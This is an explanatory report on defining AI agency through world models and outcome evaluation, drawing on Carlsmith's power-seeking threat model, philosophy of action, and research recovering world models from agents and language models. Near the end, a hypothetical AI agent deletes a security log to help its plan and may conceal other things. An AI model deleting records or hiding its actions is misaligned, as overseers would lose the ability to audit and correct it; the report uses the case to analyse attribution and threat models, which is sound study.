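# Defining AI agency by world models and the evaluation of outcomes, and what such definitions leave out

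## The definition, its origin and the ideas behind it

In writing on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), an agent is usually a system that pursues goals using some model of how the world works. Much of the argument for expecting serious harm from advanced AI concerns such agents. Its predictions about what a system will do are based on what would help the system achieve its goal. This reasoning does not apply to a system that has no goals or cannot predict the effects of its actions, although such a system may be dangerous for other reasons.

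The best-known definition of this kind comes from Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith calls the relevant capacity "agentic planning". A system has this capacity if it "makes and executes plans, in pursuit of objectives," and relies on models of the world to do so. Carlsmith does not think this is very different from agency itself, but wants to emphasize planning. It is easy to say that a microwave is trying to warm the food, or that a thermostat is trying to keep the house at a certain temperature, but much odder to say that either one is planning to.

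### A model and a ranking

Carlsmith's paradigm is a kind of human thinking, such as planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it, or working out the safest way to cut down a tree and then cutting it down. Pulling a hand away from a hot stove looks more like a reflex, a simple if-then rule in the nervous system. Carlsmith admits that the distinction quickly becomes unclear, since even elaborate planning must consist of many simple steps, and treats similarity to the paradigm as a matter of degree.

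Carlsmith describes this kind of thinking as having two parts. The planner has a model of the world that represents causal relations between its possible actions and their outcomes, and it uses this model to select actions whose outcomes rate highly by some possibly complicated set of criteria. The model is the system's *world model*, the rating is its *evaluation*, and the criteria are its *objectives*. For example, a traveller books today because she knows that flights sell out (world model) and would rather arrive on Tuesday than on Wednesday (evaluation). Other definitions share these two parts, and this report calls all such definitions *model-and-evaluation definitions*.

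Carlsmith's wording also lets a planner select *policies*. A policy is a rule that gives a system's action for each situation it may meet, such as flying if the weather is good and taking the train if the airline cancels. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians to work on such questions, separates the policy from the world model and the utility function. Given a policy, the world model assigns a probability to each possible course of events. The utility function evaluates each course with a number. This separation helps an operator work out what an AI agent was trying to do when something goes wrong. If the agent books the wrong flight, its world model may have had the wrong airport in it, or it may have ranked a cheap ticket above a convenient one, and the two faults would need different remedies.

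Some algorithms carry out (a) and (b) explicitly, by searching through possible sequences of actions and scoring them, or by working backwards from a desired end. People dispute whether humans do anything similar. Carlsmith's definition does not require settling this dispute, because a system qualifies if what it does is close enough to (a) and (b), at some level of abstraction, to justify the same predictions. This test applies whether one thinks agency ultimately lies in inner structure or in predictability.

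This definition is permissive. An agentic planner need not store its objectives as an explicit function or maximise expected utility. It need not plan all the time, and it may have no objectives until someone gives it a task. It can consist of many interacting parts, none of which plans. A system that can only answer questions may also count.

MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game such as chess or Go and uses it to plan its moves, meets the definition, as do AlphaGo and, as far as Carlsmith understood them, various self-driving cars. Thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling downhill do not. In 2021 Carlsmith was unsure about AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft with long and flexible strategies but perhaps without representing their distant consequences. He was also unsure about language models like GPT-3, because one cannot necessarily tell from their text whether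 any planning produced it. Writing an excellent business plan on request does not qualify a language model unless it writes the plan in order to promote its objectives.

Carlsmith points to Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* for the two-part gloss, a page he believes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote. The page uses "consequentialist" for a reasoner that does X because it forecasts that X will lead to an outcome it prefers, not as an ethical label. It lists what people assume when they predict that a "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that cares only about the number of paperclips, would try to make itself smarter. They assume that the AI can forecast what will happen if it improves itself and if it doesn't, and that it forecasts more paperclips if it does. They also assume that it ranks outcomes by the number of paperclips and does whatever it forecasts will lead to more. The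 prediction that the AI would try to make itself smarter depends on all of these assumptions.

Arbital distinguishes systems that make forecasts from systems that only behave as if they did. A program that has learned to play Pong may have no model of what happens when the paddle moves; it may just repeat what won last time. The difference hardly shows until the environment changes. Natural selection, for example, did not adjust at once when humans started to use birth control. Whether a system is "close enough" in Carlsmith's sense therefore depends on the range of predictions one has in mind. The Pong program may be close enough for predicting what it will do in an ordinary game, but not for predicting what it will do if someone alters the rules.

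### Beliefs and desires

Philosophers of action had a similar scheme decades earlier. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the first essay in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), Donald Davidson asked how a person's reason for doing something explains what the person did. He answered that the reason consists of a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. He called the pair the *primary reason* and held that it causes the action.

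The entry *Action* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Larry, who goes to Gus the Barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. Suppose Larry would also like a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus has some. That desire and belief would also make the trip sensible, but they are not why he went. Davidson thought that only causation could account for the difference, in that only the desire for a haircut caused Larry to go.

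Beliefs correspond to the world model in Carlsmith's gloss, and desires correspond to the evaluation. Larry's belief about the shop represents what would follow from going there, and his desire makes one outcome better than another. Davidson's causal condition also has a counterpart. The language model that writes a business plan fails Carlsmith's test much as the cream soda example fails Davidson's. The plan might well serve some objective, but no objective of the system's led to it.

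List (2025) draws the same parallel in *Can AI systems have free will?*, where a belief represents how things are, and a desire picks out a state to aim for, ranks several such states or gives them utilities. List also treats the world models that researchers report finding in language models as the kind of representation people associate with agency.

Evaluation in Carlsmith's sense differs somewhat from Davidson's pro attitudes, because ranking outcomes involves weighing considerations against one another and having a pro attitude does not. Pro attitudes include moral views, economic prejudices and passing fancies; a man may have a lifelong urge to drink a can of paint and never think it worth doing. Evaluation is therefore closer to the combined result of all a person's desires than to any one of them. Davidson was also explaining single actions after they happened, whereas Carlsmith wants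 to predict what a planner will do next.

### The missing intention

The belief-desire account is still common in the philosophy of mind and in ethics, according to *Agency*, another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Most philosophers of action, however, now agree with Michael Bratman that intentions do not reduce to beliefs and desires. An intention is a commitment to a course of action that guides conduct and resists reconsideration, whereas a desire is only a preference. In 1963 Davidson supposed that intending would be simple to understand once one understood acting with an intention, but in the introduction to his essays he writes, "I was wrong," and adds that intending came to seem the basic notion.

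For example, Larry might want a haircut and know where to get one, but put it off for three weeks. Then he decides to go on Saturday morning. Once he has decided, he turns down an invitation to breakfast that day and checks when the barber opens, although he wants the haircut no more than before and has learned nothing new about barbers.

An objection from 2024 applies the point to Carlsmith's definition. If AI systems can have something like mental states, one can imagine a system that has beliefs, in the form of a world model, and desires, in the form of evaluations of different world states, but lacks the right mechanism for forming intentions. If agency requires intentions, this system meets both parts of the definition without being an agent.

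The objection applies more strongly to the gloss than to the definition itself. Carlsmith's planner makes plans and executes them, and a plan that a system keeps to over time looks much like an intention. In the gloss, the system only selects actions, and it could select afresh at every moment. On one reading, ordinary planning software already has intentions. List quotes Miller's view, from a 2019 work on explanation in AI, that in classical AI planning the goals represent desires, the environment model represents beliefs, and the intermediate states on the way to a goal represent intentions. That seems too generous as it stands, because a program that recomputes its intermediate states at every step is not committed to any of them.

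*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes a language model agent as a large language model inside a larger program that lets it plan over longer periods. The program keeps files that record the agent's beliefs, desires, plans and observations in ordinary language, and determines how the model uses them to choose what to do. The paper's main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues presented in 2023. One agent there began with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met and invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and worked the answers into its arrangements. Agents in Smallville write a detailed plan each day, act on it, and can revise it as things happen. The plan clearly exists and shapes what the agent does, but it is less clear whether a text that the model may rewrite at any moment amounts to a commitment.

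Other writers add that a system's goals may not be its own. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) objects that AI systems get their "intentions" from outside. Another objection is that a system may not deliberate (weigh reasons before it acts). The same paper comes close to this objection when it makes "a moment of conscious decision" a condition of agency.

### Why the choice of definition matters

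No standard definition of an AI agent settles these disputes. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) does not choose one and instead uses a loose list of properties: the system can reach a goal without precise instructions, its actions affect the world with little human mediation, and it acts as if it were pursuing an objective. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines an agent as any compound software system that includes at least one AI model and takes actions in an environment. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook definition is looser still, covering anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) remarks that AI researchers generally require much less of an agent than people do when they discuss human agency.

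The differences matter because a definition decides which systems an argument about agents applies to. This is especially important for a *threat model*, a step-by-step account of how a system could cause harm and the conditions required for it to do so. In Carlsmith's threat model, capable planners seek power because power would serve their objectives, so it applies only to systems that can recognise that connection. A thermostat is an agent by the textbook definition, since it senses the temperature and switches the heating on, but the argument gives no reason to expect it to seek power. A more realistic example is a warehouse robot that has learned its routine by trial and error and has no model of what its movements lead to. It could have every property on the *AI Agent Index* list and still fall outside Carlsmith's argument. Someone who reads that a company has deployed thousands of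 "agents" therefore can't tell from that alone whether the argument covers any of them.

Strict definitions can mislead in the other direction. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) starts from the same tradition as Davidson, in which an agent's mental states explain its actions. It notes that AI systems are not known to have mental states as philosophers have historically discussed them, and takes this to suggest that they lack the fundamental characteristics of genuine agency. That may be right, but it is a poor reason to dismiss Carlsmith's threat model, which requires only that a system's behaviour can be predicted from a world model and an evaluation of outcomes. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* raises the concern that calling a product an agent draws attention away from the companies and authorities that deploy it and are responsible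 for what it does. Whether a system makes conscious decisions may well matter to questions of responsibility, but it matters for forecasting only if systems that don't make them behave differently.

Intention is a harder case, because commitment could affect behaviour directly. A system that reconsidered everything at each step might abandon a long scheme halfway through, or it might settle on the same next step each time and complete the scheme anyway. Carlsmith thought muddiness about abstractions like these was one of the most likely ways that arguments like his could mislead.

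## What counts as a model of the world

The first half of a model-and-evaluation definition requires a system to represent what would follow from its possible actions. Researchers often use "world model" more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) points out that people use the term for models of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators, and programs that predict observations and actions together. Even a policy can count as implicitly containing a model. If the term is used this loosely, nearly every learning system would meet the first half of the definition.

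*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower definition from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn to act by trial and error. If the system takes action *a* when the world is in state *s*, the world moves to a next state *s′* with probability P(*s′* | *s*, *a*). A world model is any estimate of these probabilities whose error stays within some bound. For example, if pressing a button brings the lift 90% of the time and a robot estimates 88%, its model is off by two percentage points.

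If what happens next depends only on the current state and action, a system can use estimates for single steps to predict much longer courses of events, taking each predicted state as the starting point for the next prediction. A world model in this sense must include estimates of how actions would change things, so a record of where everything is now does not qualify, however detailed it is.

### Explicit and implicit models

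Some systems, such as MuZero, have a separate component that makes these estimates, and a planner queries it. *Imagine-then-Plan* (2026) uses a language model as this component. The model predicts in words what state would follow from an action, so that an agent can look ahead before it acts.

Other systems have no such component. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), a language model learns to predict the next state and to choose the next action using the same parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Any world model it has is implicit, so a researcher has to read it out of the network's internal activity or infer it from the system's behavior.

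"Model-free" reinforcement learning trains a system to choose actions, or to estimate how valuable they are, without explicitly training it to predict states. Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour does not need internal representations of it. If he is right, a very capable system could fail to meet the first half of Carlsmith's definition, and arguments about planners would not apply to it.

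A 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby does not rule this out, although people often summarise it as proving that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues explain that it shows only that a certain kind of regulator has a deterministic policy. That policy might take the same action in every state, so it need not be a model of anything. Richens and colleagues intend their own theorem to prove a stronger result.

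### Reading a model from an agent's choices

The theorem assumes a simple kind of environment, a *controlled Markov process* with finitely many states and at least two actions. The transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. The agent always sees which state it is in.

A basic goal specifies a set of desired states or actions and whether the agent must reach them now, at the next step or eventually. Basic goals can form a sequence, and the number of goals in the sequence is its *depth*. Sequences can also be joined by "or", so that the agent needs to complete only one of them. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to carry out the steps of a repair or to find an engineer and raise the alarm.

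The agent is a *goal-conditioned policy*, a rule that takes the history so far and a goal and returns an action. Richens and colleagues assume only that the agent is competent, and nothing about how it learned or how it reasons. To be competent, the agent must have, for every goal of depth up to *n*, a chance of success at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible policy. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

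The proof works like finding out what someone thinks of a coin by offering them bets on it. Take one transition, in which action *a* in state *s* leads to *s′* with unknown probability *p*. The experimenter gives the agent a goal that it can achieve by winning either of two bets. Both bets require it to return to *s* and take action *a* there 50 times. The low bet is that *s′* will follow at most *k* times, and the high bet is that it will follow more than *k* times. The agent must begin with action *a* to take the low bet and with some other action *b* to take the high bet. It can't influence how often *s′* follows, so its best choice is the bet more likely to win, and its first action shows which one it chose.

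Suppose *p* is 0.3, so *s′* will follow about 15 times in 50. The high bet is much better if *k* is 5, and the low bet is much better if *k* is 25. The experimenter raises *k* one step at a time and watches for the agent to switch from high to low. An optimal agent switches at 15, which gives *p* as 15/50, or 0.3. A less than optimal agent may switch too early or too late, but δ limits how bad a bet it can accept, so the switch still falls within a certain range of 15. The experimenter can repeat this for every transition to recover the whole model.

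Each attempt involves two sub-goals, returning to take the action and then getting the required outcome, and the opening move adds one more. Fifty attempts therefore make a goal of depth 101. In terms of the depth *n*, the estimate *p̂* satisfies

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √[ 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

With *p* = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and a depth of *n* = 101, the error is at most about 0.07, and at a depth of 10,001 it is at most about 0.007. Even an agent with δ = 0.9, which need only do a tenth as well as the best possible policy, would need a model accurate to about 0.02 at that greater depth.

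The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If *p* is 0.001, then at depth 101 and δ = 0.1 the error bound is nearly 0.005, or almost five times the probability. An agent could therefore meet the standard even if its model treated a one-in-a-thousand accident as impossible.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, relaxes several of the assumptions. The agent may choose at random if δ is below one half, and it need not see the true state. Simpler bets also suffice, such as a choice between getting *s′* several times in a row and avoiding it several times in a row. When the agent can't see the true state, the goals still concern that state, so the agent might achieve one without knowing it. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, the result fails, because an agent to which every state looks the same could be optimal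 and know nothing about what lies behind its observations.

### Immediate goals, changed worlds and model-free agents

Whether an agent's success is evidence of a world model depends on the depth of its goals. Suppose an agent only has to achieve goals at the very next step, such as opening a door by pressing one of two buttons. It needs to know which button is more likely to work, but not whether that button works 90% of the time or 9%. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of even a perfect agent for such goals reveal nothing about the size of any transition probability. In an environment where all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal, so any pattern of choices is consistent with any probability. Such an agent might still have a world model, but its success gives no reason to think so, and the same is true of an AI system tested only on one-step tasks.

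They tested a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random wandering. As goal depth increased from 10 to 600, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.171 to 0.155 for agents with 500 steps, and from 0.066 to 0.031 for agents with 10,000 steps. Deeper goals improved the estimates very little for the inexperienced agents, presumably because those agents had little accurate knowledge to recover. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee about any of them, but the procedure still worked because the agents did well on average.

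These agents planned with explicit models, although the procedure had access only to their choices. The experiment therefore supports the recovery method, but it is not evidence that agents without an explicit model acquire an implicit one.

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) provide evidence of that kind in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*. They study agents that learn *Q-values*, which estimate how much future reward an action will bring in a given state for a given goal. An agent normally learns these values from experience. Letcher and colleagues work backwards from the values and ask what the world would have to be like for them to be right.

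With one goal, the answer may not be unique. In a maze, the value of a move depends on how far the next square is from the exit, so moves to two equally distant squares have the same value. The two squares may be at different distances from a goal elsewhere in the maze, and adding that goal would then tell them apart. When moves have random outcomes, the researchers' guarantee requires about as many goals as there are states, but far fewer can be enough in practice. In FourRooms, a small grid world, one goal was enough when moves always worked, four when wind sometimes blew the agent off course, and twenty when the agent could be teleported.

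In Reacher, a simulated arm, four goals were enough to recover the model from agents that had only learned to reach positions. New policies trained entirely inside the recovered model were nearly optimal at reaching particular velocities, which the original training had never rewarded. Agents that performed better had more accurate implicit models, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Unlike the betting procedure, this method requires access to the agent's values and reward functions as well as its behaviour.

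An earlier theorem, from *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), concerns changes to the environment instead of new goals. It shows that an agent that copes with a large enough range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment, including which variables influence which. The result covers only tasks in which the agent's decision does not affect the environment, such as classifying images. Coping with changes also requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed environment, where an agent need not know which of two simultaneous events causes the other. It does need to know this if someone may intervene on one of them.

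### Models that are accurate only in places

The 2025 theorem requires an agent to meet the same standard on every goal up to depth *n*. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a suboptimal agent cannot meet such a standard at every depth if its choices depend only on the current state and the goal. For any δ between 0 and 1, there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, on which the agent falls below the standard.

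Small shortfalls could add up. An agent that manages a step 99% as often as the best possible agent would manage a hundred such steps in a row only about 37% as often. This somewhat weakens the claim that deep enough goals guarantee an arbitrarily accurate model, because that claim holds δ fixed while *n* grows. The theorem still applies at any depth where an agent meets the standard, but real agents will probably meet it for some goals and not for others.

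Lu and colleagues therefore ask what one can certify about a single transition. In their test the agent chooses between getting *s′* exactly *r* times in *n* attempts and getting it exactly *r* + 1 times. The larger number is the better bet only if *p* is greater than (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 1), so the point at which the agent switches places *p* between two neighbouring fractions. For a δ below one half, the error satisfies

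|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ 1 / [2(*n* + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δ*p*(1 − *p*) / (1 − 2δ)

The first term shrinks faster with depth than the bound of Richens and colleagues, but the second term doesn't shrink. The new bound is therefore better when δ is small and goals are only moderately deep. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, it was 0.67% at a depth of 100, compared with 5.31% for the older bound.

They also built a maze with 625 states. When they put a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, the agent fetched the key and unlocked the door by a nearly optimal route. The agent wandered erratically and often got stuck in loops when they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed.

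To decide whether a transition passes this test, the experimenter must already know its true probability or have a good estimate of it. This is reasonable to expect in a simulator or where there are plenty of records, but not in an unfamiliar environment.

Without such outside knowledge, poor performance is hard to interpret. Lu and colleagues show that when an agent does badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour would count as doing well. An agent that keeps walking into a wall may be a bad planner, or a good planner that believes there is a door there. The problem is worse for theorems like Leonard Savage's, which let us attribute beliefs and preferences to anyone whose choices are consistent enough. Richens and colleagues note that one may be able to attribute a world model and a utility function even to a policy that picks its actions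 at random.

I would take from this that "does the system have a world model?" is often too coarse a question.

 

A system may predict the effects of its actions well in one area and badly in another. A software agent, for instance, might have an accurate model of a code repository and a poor one of the company that owns it. Carlsmith's threat model depends on the part of the system's world model that covers what power would do for the system.

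### World models in language models

Language models are trained to predict text, not explicitly to predict the effects of actions. But the text contains many descriptions of actions and their results, so, as Zhu suggests, a model may learn something about the world in the process.

The best-known early evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. According to *From Tokens to States* (2026), its internal activity encodes the full board with more than 99% accuracy. The language model Llama-2 encodes geographical locations and dates. Richens and colleagues distinguish such representations of how things are from models that predict what would happen next. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) contrasts these findings with failures to track a changing situation and to reason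 about causes over several steps.

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested whether language models can use a map they have just learned. The researchers assigned unrelated words to the squares of a grid, moved at random between neighbouring squares, and gave the model the list of words they landed on. As the list grew longer, the model's internal representations of the words came to mirror the layout of the grid. The researchers then gave the model pairs of words that illustrated a rule, such as "two squares down", and asked it to apply the rule to a new word.

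Four open-weight models from the Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families answered about 40% of questions correctly on 4-by-4 grids. For one-square rules, guessing a neighbour would have been right about 33% of the time. When the researchers told the models where each word was on the grid, accuracy rose substantially, to above 75% for some models. The models could often work out the rule and had a representation of the grid, but they mostly failed to use the two together. Lepori and colleagues call a representation *inert* if one can decode it but it plays no causal role in the response.

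In a second test, the models could reliably continue the list of words with a valid neighbour if they did so immediately. They struggled when the list was in the user's message and they had to begin a reply first, although their representations of the grid were just as good.

The researchers also tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and smaller versions of both, which reason in words before they answer. These models did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models made almost no mistakes once they had an explicit description of the grid. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

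In a reply, *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) show that the right prompt can make a large difference. They put up to 32 worked examples before the question, each with its own random walk and assignment of words to squares, so that the model could not just copy an answer. This improved performance in nine models from seven families.

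To find out why, they trained a simple classifier, or *probe*, to tell from the model's internal activity which words were neighbours. The probe did equally well with and without the worked examples, so the examples had not given the model a better map. The researchers then erased the part of the activity that carried the map and, for comparison, a random part of the same size. The map mattered more to the model's answers when the model had seen worked examples. The examples had apparently led the model to use a map it already had.

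Matsutani and colleagues say that a language model contains a world model only if one can recover the relevant features of the world from its internal representations and those representations help cause its predictions. By this standard, a language model might have a world model in one conversation and lack it in another, depending on the prompt.

### Having a model and using it

The world-model requirement excludes very few general systems. If a system does well at a wide range of goals that take many steps, both the theorem and the experiments with Q-values suggest that it has learned a world model, even if its developers used model-free training. Model-free training is therefore a weak reason to think that Carlsmith's threat model does not apply to such a system. The requirement still excludes narrow systems, such as a program that repeats whatever has won at Pong. The theorem's finite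 and unchanging environments are also much simpler than the real world, so it supports, but does not prove, the conclusion that real general systems learn world models.

But Carlsmith's planner must also plan with its model. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem proves only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

Cifuentes observes that moving at random after the first action is an optimal way to pursue the goals in the proof's bets, because they have no time limit. A program could therefore look up its first action in a table, move at random from then on, and do as well as possible on every bet. An experimenter could recover the transition probabilities from the program's choices, even though it never predicts anything.

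Such a table is less plausible for an agent that can pursue many kinds of goal. The number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no table could hold an answer for each. A general agent has to work out its answers, and a compact model of the world would be an obvious basis for them. This argument makes a world model plausible but does not prove that the agent uses one, and the experiments on language models show that a network can encode a map and make little use of it.

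Training with a world model doesn't settle the matter either. Developers can train a policy on events that a world model generates, but *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the finished policy may act without using that model.

As with the Pong program, the difference shows when circumstances change. A delivery driver might memorise the best route between every pair of addresses in a city, and someone could reconstruct much of the street map from those routes. But if a bridge closes, that driver will be stuck, while a driver who plans from a map can find another way across the river.

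## How evaluation turns a model into a choice

A driver with a map still needs a destination and a way to compare routes to it. In definitions of agency that combine a world model with an evaluation of outcomes, the evaluation provides both.

### Two flights

Suppose a travel system has to book one of two flights for a customer. It values arriving on time at 100 points and arriving late at 0. The direct flight costs 30 points and is on time with probability 0.9. The connecting flight costs 10 points and is on time with probability 0.65. The system multiplies the value of arriving on time by its probability and subtracts the cost:

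direct: 0.9 × 100 − 30 = 60

connecting: 0.65 × 100 − 10 = 55

It books the direct flight.

The two probabilities come from the world model, and the 100 comes from the evaluation. The costs come from both. The fares, say £300 and £100, are facts about the world and may be wrong in the model. The evaluation counts each £10 spent as one point lost.

Changing either the model or the evaluation can change the booking. If the connecting flight were on time with probability 0.75, it would be worth 65 and the system would choose it. The system would also choose it if arriving on time were worth only 50 points, because the direct flight would be worth 15 and the connecting flight 22.5. Someone who saw only the booking couldn't tell whether the model or the evaluation had changed, which is one reason recovering a world model from an agent's choices takes so many carefully designed goals.

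This example also shows why a ranking of outcomes may not be enough. The system books different flights depending on whether punctuality is worth 100 points or 50, even though it ranks the four possible outcomes in the same order, from best to worst: cheap and on time, expensive and on time, cheap and late, expensive and late. A ranking is enough if the system can predict with certainty what each option leads to. Otherwise it usually needs a measure of how much better one outcome is than another, which a utility function provides.

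Maximising expected value is only one way to use these numbers. A very cautious system might pick the flight with the better worst case, which is the connecting flight. A system with little time to decide might take the first flight it finds that is worth at least 50 points. Both would still choose using a world model and an evaluation.

### Targets and value estimates

Some planners have only a target state. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) describes one in which an encoder turns a camera image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and a predictor estimates how each action would change it. The user supplies a picture of the goal, such as a block in the right place, and the encoder turns that into a latent state too. The planner then simulates many sequences of actions and chooses the one whose predicted final state is closest to the goal's.

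A travel system can score both of its flights, but a robot that chooses among four movements at each of twenty steps has more than a trillion possible plans, so it has to search. The design uses the cross-entropy method, which scores a random batch of plans, keeps the best ones, generates a new batch that resembles them, and repeats. The scores depend only on the distance to the goal, so the robot's choice can be no better than that measure.

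*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) shows how much evaluation can matter. The researchers kept a trained world model fixed and changed only how the planner scored its plans. With the usual distance between latent states, the planner reached 94% of goals that were 25 steps away but only 26% of goals that were 100 steps away. With a learned measure of how reachable the goal was, it reached 98% of both, so the world model was already good enough for the distant goals. A traveller who judges her progress by her distance from a house across a river has a similar problem, because walking to the bridge may at first take her further from the house.

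Scoring only success or failure also gives a planner no reason to prefer one plan over another if neither reaches the goal within the period it considers, as *VPFlow* (2026) points out. A chess program that looked five moves ahead and scored only checkmate would rate nearly all opening moves the same.

A *value estimate*, a learned guess at how well things will go from a given state, can solve this problem. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a "critic" estimates the remaining cost of getting from a state to the goal. The planner predicts where its current plan would end and revises the plan to lower the critic's estimate for that state. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) instead trains the encoder so that the distance between two latent states approximates a value estimate. The planner can still choose whichever plan ends closest to the target,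 and that distance is now a better guide to how well things will go from there.

Value estimates blur the line between the world model and the evaluation. A chess player who likes being a rook ahead is mostly forecasting that she will win more often from such positions, so her estimate can be wrong even if she is sure that she wants to win. A value estimate may also work well with one world model and badly with another. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* reports that, with a different trained version of the world model, its learned cost reached only 34% of goals, against 70% for a cruder measure based on position and 14% for the original distance. This version's predictions drifted towards states unlike those from which the cost had been learned, and the cost was unreliable there.

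### Which systems qualify

Carlsmith's definition covers all these forms of evaluation. It does not require an explicit objective function or expected-utility maximisation, and the objectives need not be simple, long-term or constant across circumstances. The travel system would still qualify if it ranked trips by price on weekdays and by comfort at weekends, or if its objectives covered only the current booking. It need not be able to modify itself or learn while in use. Its plans may concern its own workings, such as how much computation to use on each part of a problem, and its planning need not be easy to detect.

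Such a broad definition supports only modest predictions by itself. A system whose goals end with the current booking is as much an agentic planner as one with lasting goals, but there is little reason to expect the first to pursue a scheme that takes months.

The game-playing programs MuZero, AlphaZero and AlphaGo qualify as agents because they search through possible moves and evaluate where those moves lead. A program qualifies whether its developers gave it the rules of its games, as with AlphaZero, or it had to learn a model of them, as with MuZero.

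Bottlecaps and forest fires do not qualify, because neither represents what would happen if it did something else. Both still produce a certain kind of outcome quite reliably. A bottlecap keeps the water in, and a fire can spread around an obstacle to more fuel. Carlsmith notes that fires meet many proposed definitions of agency for this reason. A thermostat comes closer, since it has a target temperature, but it turns the heating on when the room is cold without predicting what the heating will do.

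AlphaStar and GPT-3 are harder to classify, because training could have produced the same behaviour with or without planning. Carlsmith finds it similarly unclear how much planning many animals do.

The business plan in Carlsmith's discussion of language models may include a market forecast and a comparison of several strategies. This world model and evaluation are part of what the text describes, and the system need not have chosen its words because of what would happen if someone followed the plan. It might write a terrible plan just as readily if a user wanted one. The plan therefore gives no reason to expect the system to protect the business's funding or do anything else to help the business succeed.

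This could change if someone connected the language model to software that carried out the plan and revised it based on the results. The combined system might then be an agentic planner even if the language model alone was not, because Carlsmith allows a planner to consist of parts that don't plan. Who supplied the objective would not affect whether the system counted as one.

### Deviant causal chains

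To qualify, then, a system must act as it does because of its world model and its evaluation. Philosophers have found that this is not enough for intentional action. In a 1973 example from Davidson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused the movement they gave him a reason to make, but he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*.

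Something similar could happen to the travel system. Suppose it calculates that the direct flight is better, but doing so uses up the server's memory. The server restarts and sends a default booking, which happens to be for the direct flight. The system's world model and evaluation caused the higher-rated flight to be booked, but the system did not choose it.

Alfred Mele's proposed repair is that an intention must directly cause the action, which leaves no room for an attack of nerves in between. Christopher Peacocke and John Bishop require the action to be sensitive to the agent's mental states and circumstances. The climber fails this test because his grip would have loosened in the same way even if he had realised that a safety latch fastened the rope to his hips. The travel system also fails, because the server would have sent the same default booking even if the connecting flight had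 scored higher. Harry Frankfurt thought it was a mistake to look only at what happens before an action, and required the agent to guide its movements while it acts.

Deviance can also come after the action. In another of Davidson's examples, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. The usual answer is that the man did not kill his victim intentionally because the death did not happen as he had planned. Cases like the climber's are harder, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* reports that they have no standard solution. Davidson thought it hopeless to specify the right kind of causal history, and Keil's *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* defends him.

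A world model and an evaluation that cause an action are therefore not sufficient for agency in the philosopher's sense. This is acceptable in a threat model, which concerns what a system will tend to do in many situations, because deviant causal chains produce the right result only by luck. If a server crash happens to produce the right booking today, another will probably produce the wrong one before long. Luck is a poor explanation when a system keeps achieving what it rates highly while its circumstances change. Including a few harmless systems in a threat model is also usually safer than missing a dangerous one.

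The distinction matters more when someone is investigating a single incident. Suppose a security log disappears while an AI agent is working on a plan that would go better without the log. The investigator should expect the agent to conceal other things if it deleted the log to help the plan, but not if the plan overloaded the disk and corrupted the log.

### Active inference

*Active inference*, a theory from neuroscience, puts preferences into the same predictive model that represents the world. According to the theory, a brain constantly predicts what its senses will detect. When a prediction is wrong, the brain can either revise it or act to make it come true. On this view, a hungry animal eats because it predicts that it will not be hungry. In *Active Inference*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) propose basing a definition of AI agency on this theory.

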